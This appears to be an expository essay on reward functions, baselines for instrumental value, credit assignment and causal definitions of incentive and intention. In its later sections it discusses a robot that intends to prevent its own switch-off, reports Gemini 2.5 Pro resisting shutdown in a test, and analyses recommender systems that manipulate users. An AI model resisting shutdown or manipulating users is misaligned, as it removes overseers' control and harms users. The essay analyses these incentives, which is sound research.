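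A goal here is a preference between lotteries whose outcomes are histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Write A ≿ B if the goal's owner likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ∼ B if the owner is indifferent. The mixture qA + (1 − q)B gives A with probability q and B otherwise. There are five axioms.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
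- Independence: A ≿ B exactly when qA + (1 − q)C ≿ qB + (1 − q)C, for any C and any q strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The first four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and a preference that satisfies them has a utility function u whose expected value ranks all lotteries. The fifth is new. In terms of u it requires that

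u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A means step t followed by A. Bowling and colleagues also state it without utilities, as indifference between two mixtures. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B, and the other gives t·B with the same probability and otherwise A.

Their Markov reward theorem says that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

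u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every history h, with u = 0 for the empty history. A Markov reward is one that depends only on the latest step. The first four axioms alone already yield a reward of sorts, namely the change in u as each step is added, but it may depend on the entire past.

The theorem also covers goal probability, because it lets the discount vary from step to step. Let u be 1 for every history that contains the parcel and 0 for every other history. An owner with this utility wants only the highest chance of the parcel. The equation holds if we set r = 1 and γ(t) = 0 for the step in which the robot gets the parcel, and r = 0 and γ(t) = 1 for every other step. The discount of 0 ensures that nothing after the first arrival counts. So goal probability satisfies all five axioms, provided the robot's observations show when it has the parcel.

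The theorem is also relevant to the problem with reward shaping. The same behaviour can be optimal under many reward functions, but Bowling and colleagues prove that the full preference between histories determines the reward up to a positive scale factor. These preferences reveal more because histories can stop anywhere. For example, we can ask the owner whether stopping everything the moment the robot had the key would be any better than if it had done nothing. An owner with the original reward would say no, and an owner with the shaped reward, which gives 0.81 for fetching the key, would say yes, even though the robot's optimal policy is the same for both.

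### Goals that need a memory

Abel and colleagues consider tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the trajectories that an agent might follow. For each of these three types, they prove that there is an environment with a task that no Markov reward function captures. One such task is "always move the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position.

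A smaller version shows why. A robot in a corridor has to pass two pillars, each on the left or on the right, and its owner wants it to pass both on the same side. The state records only which pillar comes next. Suppose some reward function makes both acceptable policies, left-left and right-right, optimal. Then left and right are both optimal at each pillar, so left-right and right-left are optimal too, although the owner rejects them.

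The owner wants the robot to pass the second pillar on the same side as the first, which breaks the fifth axiom. Under that axiom, adding a step at the front can weaken or erase a preference between two continuations but cannot reverse it.

Goal probability is still well defined in the pillar example. If the robot will pass the second pillar on the left 80% of the time, then going left at the first has a goal probability of 0.8 and going right 0.2. But we still need an action value that agrees with these probabilities. We can define one by having the state record on which side the robot passed the first pillar. "Both on the same side" is then a state the robot can reach, a reward of 1 for reaching it captures the goal, and with a discount of 1 we again have Q = p. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel and others showed in 2022 that enlarging the state in this way resolves such cases.

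The same remedy works for deadlines. Suppose the owner needs the parcel within three steps. An extra step at the start doesn't matter if the robot would otherwise have arrived after one step, but it matters a lot if the robot would have arrived after three, because the parcel is then late. No single factor γ(t) fits both cases, but including a clock in the state solves the problem.

To estimate how common such goals are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. In nearly all the settings, some sets had no such reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people rarely want a random collection of policies, so we can't tell from these figures how often real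 goals lack a suitable reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any single policy there is a reward function that makes it optimal, at least if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as a notation and preferences as what the notation means, but it overstates the theorem. Its informal version is that *every* finite environment contains an inexpressible set of policies, while the original theorem is only that some do. The parcel example is a counterexample to the stronger claim. The robot chooses once among three actions, and we can make any selection of them optimal by giving those actions equal values and the rest lower ones.

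### Goals that a memory does not rescue

Other goals violate the classic axioms, and a richer state may not help with these. Suppose there is no key, and the landlord allows the robot to force the door on at most half of its visits on average. The owner wants the best chance of getting the parcel within that limit. The best policy is to toss a coin, force the door on heads and recharge on tails, which gives a goal probability of 0.3. No reward function can give the coin toss a higher expected return than both forcing the door and recharging, because its expected return is the average of theirs.

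The independence axiom fails here. Recharging for sure is better than forcing the door for sure, which exceeds the limit. If each option is mixed half and half with recharging, the first is still recharging for sure, but the second becomes the coin toss, which is within the limit and has the better chance of the parcel, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that goals of this kind can also violate continuity. With such a goal, a higher goal probability makes a policy better only while the policy stays within the limit.

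*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that many biological goals have this form. An animal may have to gather food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget", and it needs to keep its temperature and acidity within lethal limits rather than maximise them. This is right if the limit applies to an average, as the landlord's does. But a lethal temperature kills the animal whenever it is reached, whatever the average over the animal's possible lives. If the state includes the animal's temperature, a reward that stops at death can express that sort of limit.

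Some owners care about the battery only when two policies have exactly the same chance of getting the parcel. For them, a policy with a higher chance of getting the parcel is always better, whatever the value of c. Yet Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can't express such a ranking, except in degenerate cases. More generally, they show that a single reward can replace several only if the goal amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of them.

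In the parcel example with a discount of 1, forcing the door has p = 0.6. A policy that fetches the key 66% of the time and otherwise recharges has p = 0.594 and earns 0.238 on average from recharging. The owner prefers forcing the door, but a reward of R for the parcel reproduces this preference only if 0.006R is greater than 0.238, so R must be above about 40. If the robot fetches the key 66.6% of the time, R must be above about 390. The closer the two probabilities are, the larger the reward has to be, and no finite R is enough for all policies. If the robot only chooses between the three plain actions, however, any R above 1.17 gives the owner's ranking, and an engineer could reasonably settle for such a reward.

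One could also keep the rewards separate. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward with several components can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. But an action then has several expected returns, so "a higher return" no longer has a single meaning.

Expected return also doesn't account for attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. We can model this caution by applying a concave function to the return, such as f(G) = G − 0.5G². In the parcel example, fetching the key gives a return of 0.9 with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.405) ≈ 0.446. Recharging has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.245 = 0.455. A cautious owner would therefore have the robot recharge,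 despite the lower expected return.

With only one choice to make, we could get the same result by raising the reward for recharging. That stops working when the right choice depends on what the agent has already received. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1, with a penalty for the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. The agent has to remember its first reward to do this, so a richer state helps here too.

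Goal probability holds up better than expected return does in one important case. If the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't, and nothing else matters to it, then the return is 1 or 0, and for any increasing function f

E[f(G)] = f(0) + p · [f(1) − f(0)]

This rises with p whether f is risk-averse or risk-seeking. Risk aversion can change the ranking only if there are at least three different returns, for example when the robot can end up with a late parcel, a full battery or nothing.

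Completeness is the hardest axiom to do without. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mentions justice and mercy as virtues that may be impossible to compare, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the exclusion of incomparable goals among the drawbacks of accepting the hypothesis. Hamidi and Deacon find incomparability in evolution, since there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. They may be right, but their example concerns the products of evolution, not the goals of any one organism. A more relevant case would be an owner who cannot say whether a better chance of the parcel makes up for a flat battery. For this owner, higher p still settles the choice between actions that leave the battery equally full. When the charge differs, we can calculate p for every action and still have no answer to which is better.

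## Instrumentally valuable compared with what?

In the parcel example, forcing the door improves the robot's chances if it would otherwise have recharged, but reduces them if it would otherwise have fetched the key. The comparative definition of instrumental value therefore depends on the baseline, of which there are at least four.

### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is a default action, such as whatever the robot does when it has no orders. If the default is recharging, forcing the door raises the probability of reaching the goal by 0.6. If there is no natural default, one can leave the action out and see what changes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists methods that score an agent's turns this way.

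Another baseline is the average over the actions the agent's policy might take. A robot that picks one of the three actions uniformly at random gets the parcel with probability (0.6 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.5, so forcing the door, with probability 0.6, is worth +0.1. The advantage, Q − V, is the same comparison applied to expected returns. The random robot's expected return is about 0.70, so forcing the door has an advantage of −0.10, even though it gives a better-than-average chance of getting the parcel.

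A stricter baseline is the best alternative. If the action is forcing the door, the best alternative is fetching the key. Only the best action in a state can have a positive value on this measure.

Finally, we can compare an action with a specific alternative, as Sienicki and Sienicki do with continued operation and accepting interruption. In their general definition, one policy takes action a, the other takes action b, and both then follow the same continuation. The comparison includes the costs of both actions. Even if action a is preferred to action b, it may not be the best action available.

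| Action | Against recharging | Against a random choice | Against the best alternative | Against fetching the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Fetch key | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Recharge | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The sign for forcing the door changes between columns, but the order of the three actions stays the same. Three of the baselines subtract the same number from every action, which can't change the order. The best-alternative baseline subtracts a smaller number from the key, the best action, than from the other two, which only increases the key's lead. Someone choosing among actions in one state can therefore use any of these baselines, or none. In each case, a higher value guarantees a higher return under the same conditions as a higher goal probability does.

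The order can change when we compare actions in different states. Suppose the key to a second door is lost, so the robot can only force it, with a 30% chance of success, or recharge. A random choice between the two succeeds 15% of the time, so forcing this door is worth +0.15. Forcing the first door is worth only +0.1, even though it is twice as likely to succeed.

The policy's average also changes as the agent learns. Fetching the key has an advantage of +0.4 for a robot that chooses at random and 0 for one that always fetches it, although the key and the lock are the same. The advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, always sum to zero, so under a good policy, good actions have small advantages and mistakes have large negative ones.

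This makes the advantage a poor measure of how much a habit matters, but a convenient one for learning. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of an action in proportion to how well it did. Subtracting a baseline b(s) from every score leaves the expected change as it was, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

Σ b(s) · ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and the sums are over actions. A well-chosen baseline reduces the noise in the estimates because the learner no longer has to infer from chance variation that a score of 0.6 is mediocre.

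Using the same continuation on both sides keeps the comparison fair, but it can hide what an action makes possible. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) construct a process with a "skill" branch, where the agent's last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, and a "luck" branch, where a coin toss decides. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5 on both, so entering either branch has an advantage of 0. If the agent learned to choose the right last action, the skill branch would be worth 1 and the luck branch still 0.5. To capture this potential, Li and colleagues replace the agent's actions in many combinations and divide the total effect among the actions using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Their method also needs a baseline, for which they list random behaviour, a fixed reference policy and the agent's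 own policy. They use the agent's own policy for training.

### What it takes to promote an end

Philosophers face the same problem when they say that we have reason to do what *promotes* our ends. A natural proposal is that an action promotes an end if it makes the end more likely, but philosophers disagree about which baseline that likelihood should be compared with.

Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), takes the baseline to be the chance that the end is achieved if the agent does nothing. Forcing the door and fetching the key both promote getting the parcel relative to this default-action baseline.

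One could instead compare doing the action with *not* doing it. We then need to know what the agent would do instead. If the random robot doesn't force the door, it fetches the key or recharges with equal probability and succeeds 45% of the time, so forcing raises the chance by 0.15. This baseline always agrees in sign with the policy's average, because

p(a) − P(goal) = (1 − π(a)) · [p(a) − P(goal | not a)]

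which for forcing the door is 0.1 = ⅔ × 0.15.

Justin Snedegar, in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion* (2014), argues that promotion is relative to a set of alternatives. On this view, forcing the door promotes getting the parcel when the alternative is recharging, but not when the alternative is fetching the key. This is close to naming a rival action as the baseline for comparison.

Backups are a problem for the do-nothing baseline. Suppose a second robot will fetch the key if the first does nothing. The chance of getting the parcel is then 0.9 whether the first robot fetches the key or does nothing, so on Schroeder's baseline, its fetching the key doesn't promote getting the parcel. Yet if the first robot fetches the key, unlocks the door and carries the parcel out, it has obviously used an effective means to that end.

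Calling the robot's trip pointless makes sense when the robot is deciding whether to go, since the parcel would very probably arrive anyway, but it is an odd way to describe how the parcel got here. Deciding what to do requires comparing an action with what would happen otherwise, while explaining a success requires finding the actions that brought it about. The two can give different answers whenever there is a backup.

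### Credit in hindsight

Each time a learning agent succeeds, as when the robot gets the parcel, it needs to work out which of its past actions to repeat. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) proposes looking backwards from the outcome, using the probability that the robot took a particular action given that it reached the goal.

By the definition of conditional probability,

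P(a | s, goal) = π(a | s) · P(goal | s, a) / P(goal | s)

and dividing by π(a | s), the probability of the action before we know the outcome, gives

P(a | s, goal) / π(a | s) = P(goal | s, a) / P(goal | s)

If the random robot runs 300 times, 100 for each action, it succeeds in 60 of the runs in which it forces the door, 90 of those in which it fetches the key, and none of those in which it recharges. It therefore fetches the key in 90 of the 150 successful runs, a share of 0.6, compared with a third of all runs. The left side is 0.6/0.333 = 1.8 and the right side is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The ratio is 0.4/0.333 = 1.2 for forcing the door and 0 for recharging.

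Harutyunyan and colleagues call an action "instrumental" to reaching a state if this ratio is above 1. A ratio of 1 means that the action is irrelevant, and a ratio below 1 means that it makes reaching the state less likely. Both forcing the door and fetching the key are instrumental. The baseline is still the policy's average. Subtracting 1 from the ratio and multiplying by P(goal | s) gives the difference from that average, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the key and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for forcing.

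It therefore has the same limitation. Once the robot has the key, it always unlocks the door, so it unlocked the door in every run that passed through that state, successful or not. The ratio for unlocking is 1, so unlocking counts as "irrelevant", even though the robot never got the parcel from that state without unlocking the door.

What the backward view offers is a way to learn from more of the data. The paper proves that

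Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[ Σ γᵏ · (hₖ / π(a | s)) · rₖ ]

where the sum runs over later steps k, rₖ is the reward at step k, and hₖ is the probability that the agent's first action was a, given the state it was in at step k. The expectation is over runs of the ordinary policy, whatever its first action was. For fetching the key, a third of all runs reach the state of standing at the door with the key. In all of those the first action was to fetch it, so hₖ is 1 and the weight is 3. The formula gives 0 + ⅓ × 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as it should. Where several actions lead to the same later state, one run can update the values of all of them.

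A second version conditions on the final return instead of a later state. It requires that every action could have produced every return that the policy can produce. This condition fails in the parcel example, because only the key leads to a return of 0.9 and only recharging leads to 0.7. The formula would give the key an advantage of 0.54, when the true advantage is 0.11.

The hindsight probabilities are also hard to learn, because they depend on both the policy and the world. If the robot learns to fetch the key 80% of the time and takes each of the other two actions 10% of the time, the key's share of the successes rises from 0.6 to 0.92, while its chance of leading to the parcel stays at 0.9. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, found that the method's main weakness in practice was that its estimates lagged behind the changing policy. When he supplied the exact hindsight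 probabilities, the method clearly outperformed the standard one on all his tasks.

Recent work avoids some of this estimation. *GraphHCA* (2026) covers tasks in which each action leads to a known next state, so P(goal | s, a) is the success probability of that state. For example, fetching the key takes the robot from a state with a success probability of 0.5 to one with 0.9, which again gives a ratio of 1.8. Forcing the door doesn't fit this setting because its result is uncertain. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gets the hindsight probabilities from a language model by including the outcome in the prompt and relying on the model's knowledge of the world to identify the actions that led to it. This avoids training a separate estimator, but the probability the model assigns to an action may differ from how often the agent actually takes it in episodes with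 that outcome.

### When the choice and the success have a common cause

So far we have assumed that runs in the same state differ only in the action and in luck. Suppose instead that half the doors are flimsy and half are solid. Forcing always opens a flimsy door and opens a solid one 20% of the time, so it still works 60% of the time on average. The key works 90% of the time on both. The robot can see which kind it faces, so it forces the flimsy doors and fetches the key for the solid ones, but its log records only the action and the outcome.

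In the log, forcing succeeds every time, fetching the key succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot succeeds in 95% of runs overall. The hindsight ratio is 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 for forcing and 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.95 for fetching the key, so forcing looks instrumental and fetching the key looks harmful. An engineer who believed this and had the robot force every door would reduce its success rate from 95% to 60%.

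Bayes' rule describes the log correctly, but P(goal | a) is the success rate in the runs where the robot *chose* a, not the success rate we would get by *making* it do a. The two differ because the kind of door affects both the choice and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more generally that choosing to reach a state doesn't necessarily improve success just because successful runs pass through that state more often.

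In a proper MDP the problem goes away, because the policy responds only to the state and we compare actions within one state. So the engineer should add the kind of door to the recorded state. The log contains no case of the robot forcing a solid door, so the engineer also needs some runs in which the robot picks its action at random.

Adding irrelevant details to the state makes the hindsight probabilities harder to estimate. Schubert therefore gave his learner a causal graph of the task, so it could ignore the parts of the state that don't contribute to the outcome. This version always did better than the original when he added irrelevant details to the tasks.

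### Necessary and sufficient means

Now suppose there is no confounding and we know both success rates exactly, 0.9 for the key and 0.6 for forcing. The robot has just fetched the key and got the parcel. Did it need the key, or would forcing have worked too?

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities for such questions. Applied to fetching the key, with forcing the door as the alternative, they are:

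- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that forcing would have failed, given that the robot fetched the key and succeeded.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the key would have worked, given that the robot forced the door and failed.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the chance that the robot would succeed with the key and fail by forcing.

All three depend on what would happen on the *same* occasion under two different actions, but the robot can take only one of them. Success rates only partly determine how often each pair of outcomes would occur. The columns below show three ways of dividing occasions among the four possible pairs, all with success rates of 0.9 for the key and 0.6 for forcing.

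| What would work | Key works wherever forcing does | Independent | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the key (PNS) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Only forcing | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |

Tian and Pearl prove that, without further assumptions,

max[0, p(a) − p(b)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[p(a), 1 − p(b)]

and that no tighter bounds are possible. Here the PNS lies between 0.3 and 0.4. No number of further trials with the key or with forcing would narrow this range, because it doesn't come from a shortage of data.

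An assumption can narrow this range. Tian and Pearl's monotonicity assumption is that forcing never works where the key would fail, and under it the PNS is exactly 0.3. Li and colleagues assume instead that chance events after different actions are independent, which gives 0.36. They point out that any MDP can be represented this way, so the assumption doesn't restrict the MDP. This also means we can't tell from the MDP whether the assumption is true.

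Without confounding, the probability of necessity is the PNS divided by 0.9, or between 0.33 and 0.44. So after a successful trip for the key, forcing the door would more likely than not have worked too. Courts often hold someone responsible for a harm only if the exposure they caused more than doubled its risk. Tian and Pearl show that this test is a cautious version of "more probable than not", since doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least 0.5. The key multiplies the chance of getting the parcel by only 1.5. The probability of sufficiency is much higher, between 0.75 and 1, so a robot that failed to force a door would probably have got in with the key.

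The range narrows to a single value when either action is certain to succeed or certain to fail. For example, fetching the key has a PNS of exactly 0.9 compared with recharging, which never gets the parcel. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies the PNS to single steps in a language model's reasoning. If the original chain always reaches the right answer, the PNS of a step is the chance that a corrupted version of that step leads to a wrong answer.

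The PNS is a poor guide to choice, however, because it measures how often an action would turn failure into success and ignores how often it would do the opposite. For example, an odd key that opens all of the 40% of doors that resist forcing, and no others, has a PNS of 0.4 against forcing. The ordinary key's PNS is 0.3 under monotonicity. Yet the odd key gets the parcel 40% of the time and the ordinary one 90%. A higher PNS against the same rival guarantees a higher goal probability only if neither action would ever fail where the rival would have succeeded. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) raises a different objection, using a bank's loan decisions to argue that the PNS can rank the wrong one of two causes higher when we want to explain a single case.

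### Training with counterfactual credit

*PAPO-VLA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these ideas to train robots whose models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. It builds on the usual training method, GRPO, which scores a whole run against other runs of the same task and gives every action in it the same credit. *PAPO-VLA* adds a bonus for the actions that matter most, such as closing the gripper on a mug. It selects abrupt changes of movement in runs that went well, then replaces each with a slightly altered action and measures how much the expected reward drops. To measure "sufficiency", it lets the policy choose the later actions afresh, and to measure "necessity", it keeps the later actions as they were. The bonus depends on the harmonic mean of the two drops, which is high only if both drops are large.

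Guo and colleagues define an action's importance as its PNS but compute something else. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each drop is the difference in success probability, with negative values set to zero. This is the lower bound on the PNS. For using the key rather than forcing, the bound would be 0.3, whatever the true PNS. In effect, the method compares each action with a slightly altered one and discards the cases where the altered action does better.

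On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time on average, compared with 76% without the two causal terms. But the 76% is an average over four groups of tasks, and the result for each group is identical to the one listed for OpenVLA, an existing model that had none of this training. Removing the causal terms should still leave the ordinary GRPO training in place, and it is very unlikely that this training would leave all four results unchanged. The 20-point gap may therefore include the benefit of reinforcement learning itself. The versions with only one of the two terms reached 87% and 89%, which is better evidence that the combination helps.

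A robot that forces a door can't also find out what would have happened if it had used the key on that occasion, but some software agents can come close to making this comparison. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) trains language models that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search engine and the grading involve no chance, so the only randomness comes from the random numbers the model uses to pick its words. The researchers change one decision, such as a search query, and replay the rest of the run with the same random numbers. If the change makes little difference, the replay usually ends the same way and the decision gets no credit. With fresh random numbers, such a decision would often get credit or blame by chance.

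In the parcel example, a run with the key and a run with forcing end differently 42% of the time if their luck is independent, so the difference between their outcomes has a variance of 0.42 − 0.3² = 0.33. If they share the same luck and the key works wherever forcing does, they end differently 30% of the time and the variance falls to 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.21. The average difference is 0.3 in both cases. Sharing luck helps more when effects are small, because the number of replays needed to find the sign of an effect of size Δ grows in proportion to 1/Δ² with independent luck, but only to 1/Δ with shared luck, as long as reversals are rare.

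On seven question-answering benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained in this way gave the exact answer 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 42.0% for GRPO. A more informative comparison is with a method that also replays runs with one decision changed and generates as much text, but draws fresh random numbers, which reached 44.3%. Reusing the same random numbers also reduced the share of decisions that received credit of the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. The experiments used small models and one kind of tool, and the approach depends on tools that give the same result every time or whose results can be stored.

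Even here, the replays don't determine the PNS. They show how often a change of decision turns failure into success and how often it does the reverse, but both frequencies depend on how the program converts random numbers into words. A different scheme with the same word probabilities would pair successes and failures differently. Surio and colleagues prove that the average difference is the same under any such scheme, so the advantage they estimate is unaffected.

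## When is an action taken for the sake of one of its effects?

We can use goal probabilities and baselines to measure how much an action helps, but not to determine why an agent takes it. When the robot goes for the key, it gets the key, usually gets the parcel, and scuffs the hall floor. All three are effects of the trip, but only some make it worthwhile.

We can distinguish an effect the robot acts for from a side effect by asking whether it would still go for the key if that effect were going to happen anyway. It would still go if the floor were going to get scuffed anyway, but if somebody were going to hand it the parcel anyway, it could stay at the door and recharge. So the robot goes for the sake of the parcel, and the scuffed floor is a side effect. The causal definition of instrumental value makes this test exact.

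### The parcel example as a causal model

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) describes decisions with a *structural causal influence model*, which consists of a diagram of variables and a rule for computing each one. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. A decision variable is the agent's choice, a utility variable is something the agent tries to maximise, and a chance variable is anything else. An arrow from A to a decision means that the agent knows A when it chooses.

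Each chance or utility variable depends on the variables with arrows into it and on its own random input. These inputs are the only source of randomness. A *setting* assigns a value to every input, for example "the door would resist force and the lock would open". The decision has no rule until the agent picks a policy. Once the agent has picked one, the setting determines the value of every variable.

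The parcel example needs six variables.

| Variable | Kind | How it gets its value |
|---|---|---|
| D, the plan | Decision | The robot chooses |
| K, having the key | Chance | Yes if the robot goes to fetch it |
| P, getting the parcel | Chance | By force, if the door gives way (0.6); through the lock, if the robot has the key and the lock doesn't jam (0.9) |
| B, a full battery | Chance | Yes if the robot recharges |
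| S, a scuffed floor | Chance | Yes if the robot goes to fetch the key |
| U, the return | Utility | 1 for the parcel, or 0.9 after a trip for the key, plus 0.7 for a full battery |

The robot can force the door, fetch the key and unlock the door, or recharge. We add a fourth plan, worth 0, in which the robot tries the lock without fetching the key.

An *intervention* replaces a variable's rule with another. If we put the key in the robot's hand, K is "yes" whatever the robot chose. This differs from observing that the robot has the key, which would tell us that the robot had gone to fetch it.

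### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt and colleagues use interventions to ask whether an agent has a reason to care how its decision affects a variable X. Let X_d be the value X would have if the decision were d. Let U(X_d) be the utility if the agent keeps to its policy but X alone takes the value X_d. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision d for which

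E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations are conditional on what the agent knows when it decides.

The robot's optimal plan is to fetch the key, which gives a return of 0.81. If the robot made the trip but K took the value it has under recharging, the robot would reach the lock without a key and get 0, so it has an incentive on the key. If S instead took the value it has under recharging, the floor would be unmarked but the return would still be 0.81, so the robot has no incentive on the floor.

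The robot has an instrumental control incentive on the battery, even though its best plan leaves the battery alone. This is because if the robot fetched the key and B took the value it has under recharging, the robot would get 0.81 + 0.7 = 1.51. The definition identifies the variables through which a decision matters to the agent, whether or not the agent acts for their sake.

It does exclude variables that the agent can't influence. The robot would gain from a lock that never jammed, so the lock has what decision theorists call value of control, but none of the robot's plans changes the lock.

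Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility, so we can often rule out an incentive from the diagram alone. The path D → K → P → U passes through the key, so an incentive on the key is possible. No arrow leaves S, so no choice of probabilities or rewards could give the robot an incentive on the floor in this diagram. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive. If the lock always jammed, the arrow from K to P could stay in the diagram, but the robot would have no use for the key.

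This test can help designers before they know any of the numbers. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and gets its utility from a user's clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions, for example by making the user more emotional and therefore more predictable. They suggest replacing actual clicks with the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences would predict. This removes the path from the posts through the user's opinions to the utility, so changing the opinions no longer affects the utility. The path returns if the separate model learns from clicks that earlier posts influenced.

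### The definition of intention

An incentive exists whether or not the agent acts on it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define which effects an agent chose its policy for. In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

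In the first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 30, so the fire gains him 70 and doing nothing gains him 0. Bob does not intend to destroy the car, because doing nothing would still be worth 0 if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He does intend to get the payout, because doing nothing would be worth 100, more than setting the fire, if the insurer were going to pay anyway. If Bob is certain that the car will burn, a court might hold that he indirectly intended this, but the definition covers only direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome.

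Now suppose Bob has to pay Alice 20 for the car. The fire gains him 50, and would gain him 70 if the car survived, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the car. He still does not intend to destroy it, because if he did nothing and the car were destroyed anyway, the outcome would be worth −20 to him. An agent can have an incentive on a variable because it would like to avoid its action's effect on that variable.

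Intention also covers means. To fetch coffee, a robot has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before it finishes. Suppose the coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility and each of these steps subtracts 1, so the whole plan has a utility of 7. If the beans were already there, a plan that skipped getting them would have a utility of 8, so the robot intends to get the beans. By the same calculation, it intends to operate the machine and to stay on, even though its utility depends only on coffee and effort. If nobody would ever switch it off, it would stay on under every plan, so it would not intentionally cause itself to stay on.

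Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from July 2025, describes a similar case, in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down in a test environment built by Palisade Research. The investigators read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. This fits the view that it treated staying on as a means to finishing the task, though the evidence comes from one environment.

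### Several reasons and different settings

Sometimes no single effect explains the choice. Suppose Alice gives to charity at a cost of 6. Helping people is worth 5 to her, looking good to her friends 4 and the tax deduction 3, so giving is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If people would get help even if she kept her money, she would still give, because keeping it would be worth only 5. But if she could get any two of these benefits without giving, she would keep her money, because even the least valuable pair is worth 7. She also gets the charity's newsletter, which is worth nothing to her.

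The full definition therefore guarantees a *set* of outcomes, which must be as small as possible. Each of the three benefits belongs to some smallest set, so Alice intends all three. The newsletter belongs to none, because any set that includes it can be made smaller by dropping it.

Formally, suppose the agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if we can choose a set of variables Y that includes O, choose settings in which to guarantee each of them, with e among the settings for O, and find an alternative policy π′ such that

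E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the chosen outcomes guaranteed]

The inequality must not hold for any smaller choice of variables or settings. Guaranteeing an outcome here means giving the variable the value it would have had under π. The alternative π′ comes from a *reference set* of policies the agent could have followed instead.

Ward and colleagues' main example is a recommender system whose user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability. The system knows which one the user likes, and it can show comedy, drama or something addictive. It gets a utility of 1 if the user watches, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches their taste. Two policies are therefore optimal. A helpful one matches the user's taste, and a manipulative one always shows addictive content.

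A system with the manipulative policy intends to make drama lovers watch, because always showing comedy would be worth 0.5 and guaranteeing that drama lovers watch would raise this to 1. Comparing the manipulative policy with always showing drama gives the same result for comedy lovers. But if the reference set contained only the helpful policy, the system would intend nothing, because the helpful policy is already as good as the manipulative one without any guarantee. Getting the user to watch therefore explains why the system doesn't show comedy to everyone, but not why it manipulates users instead of helping them.

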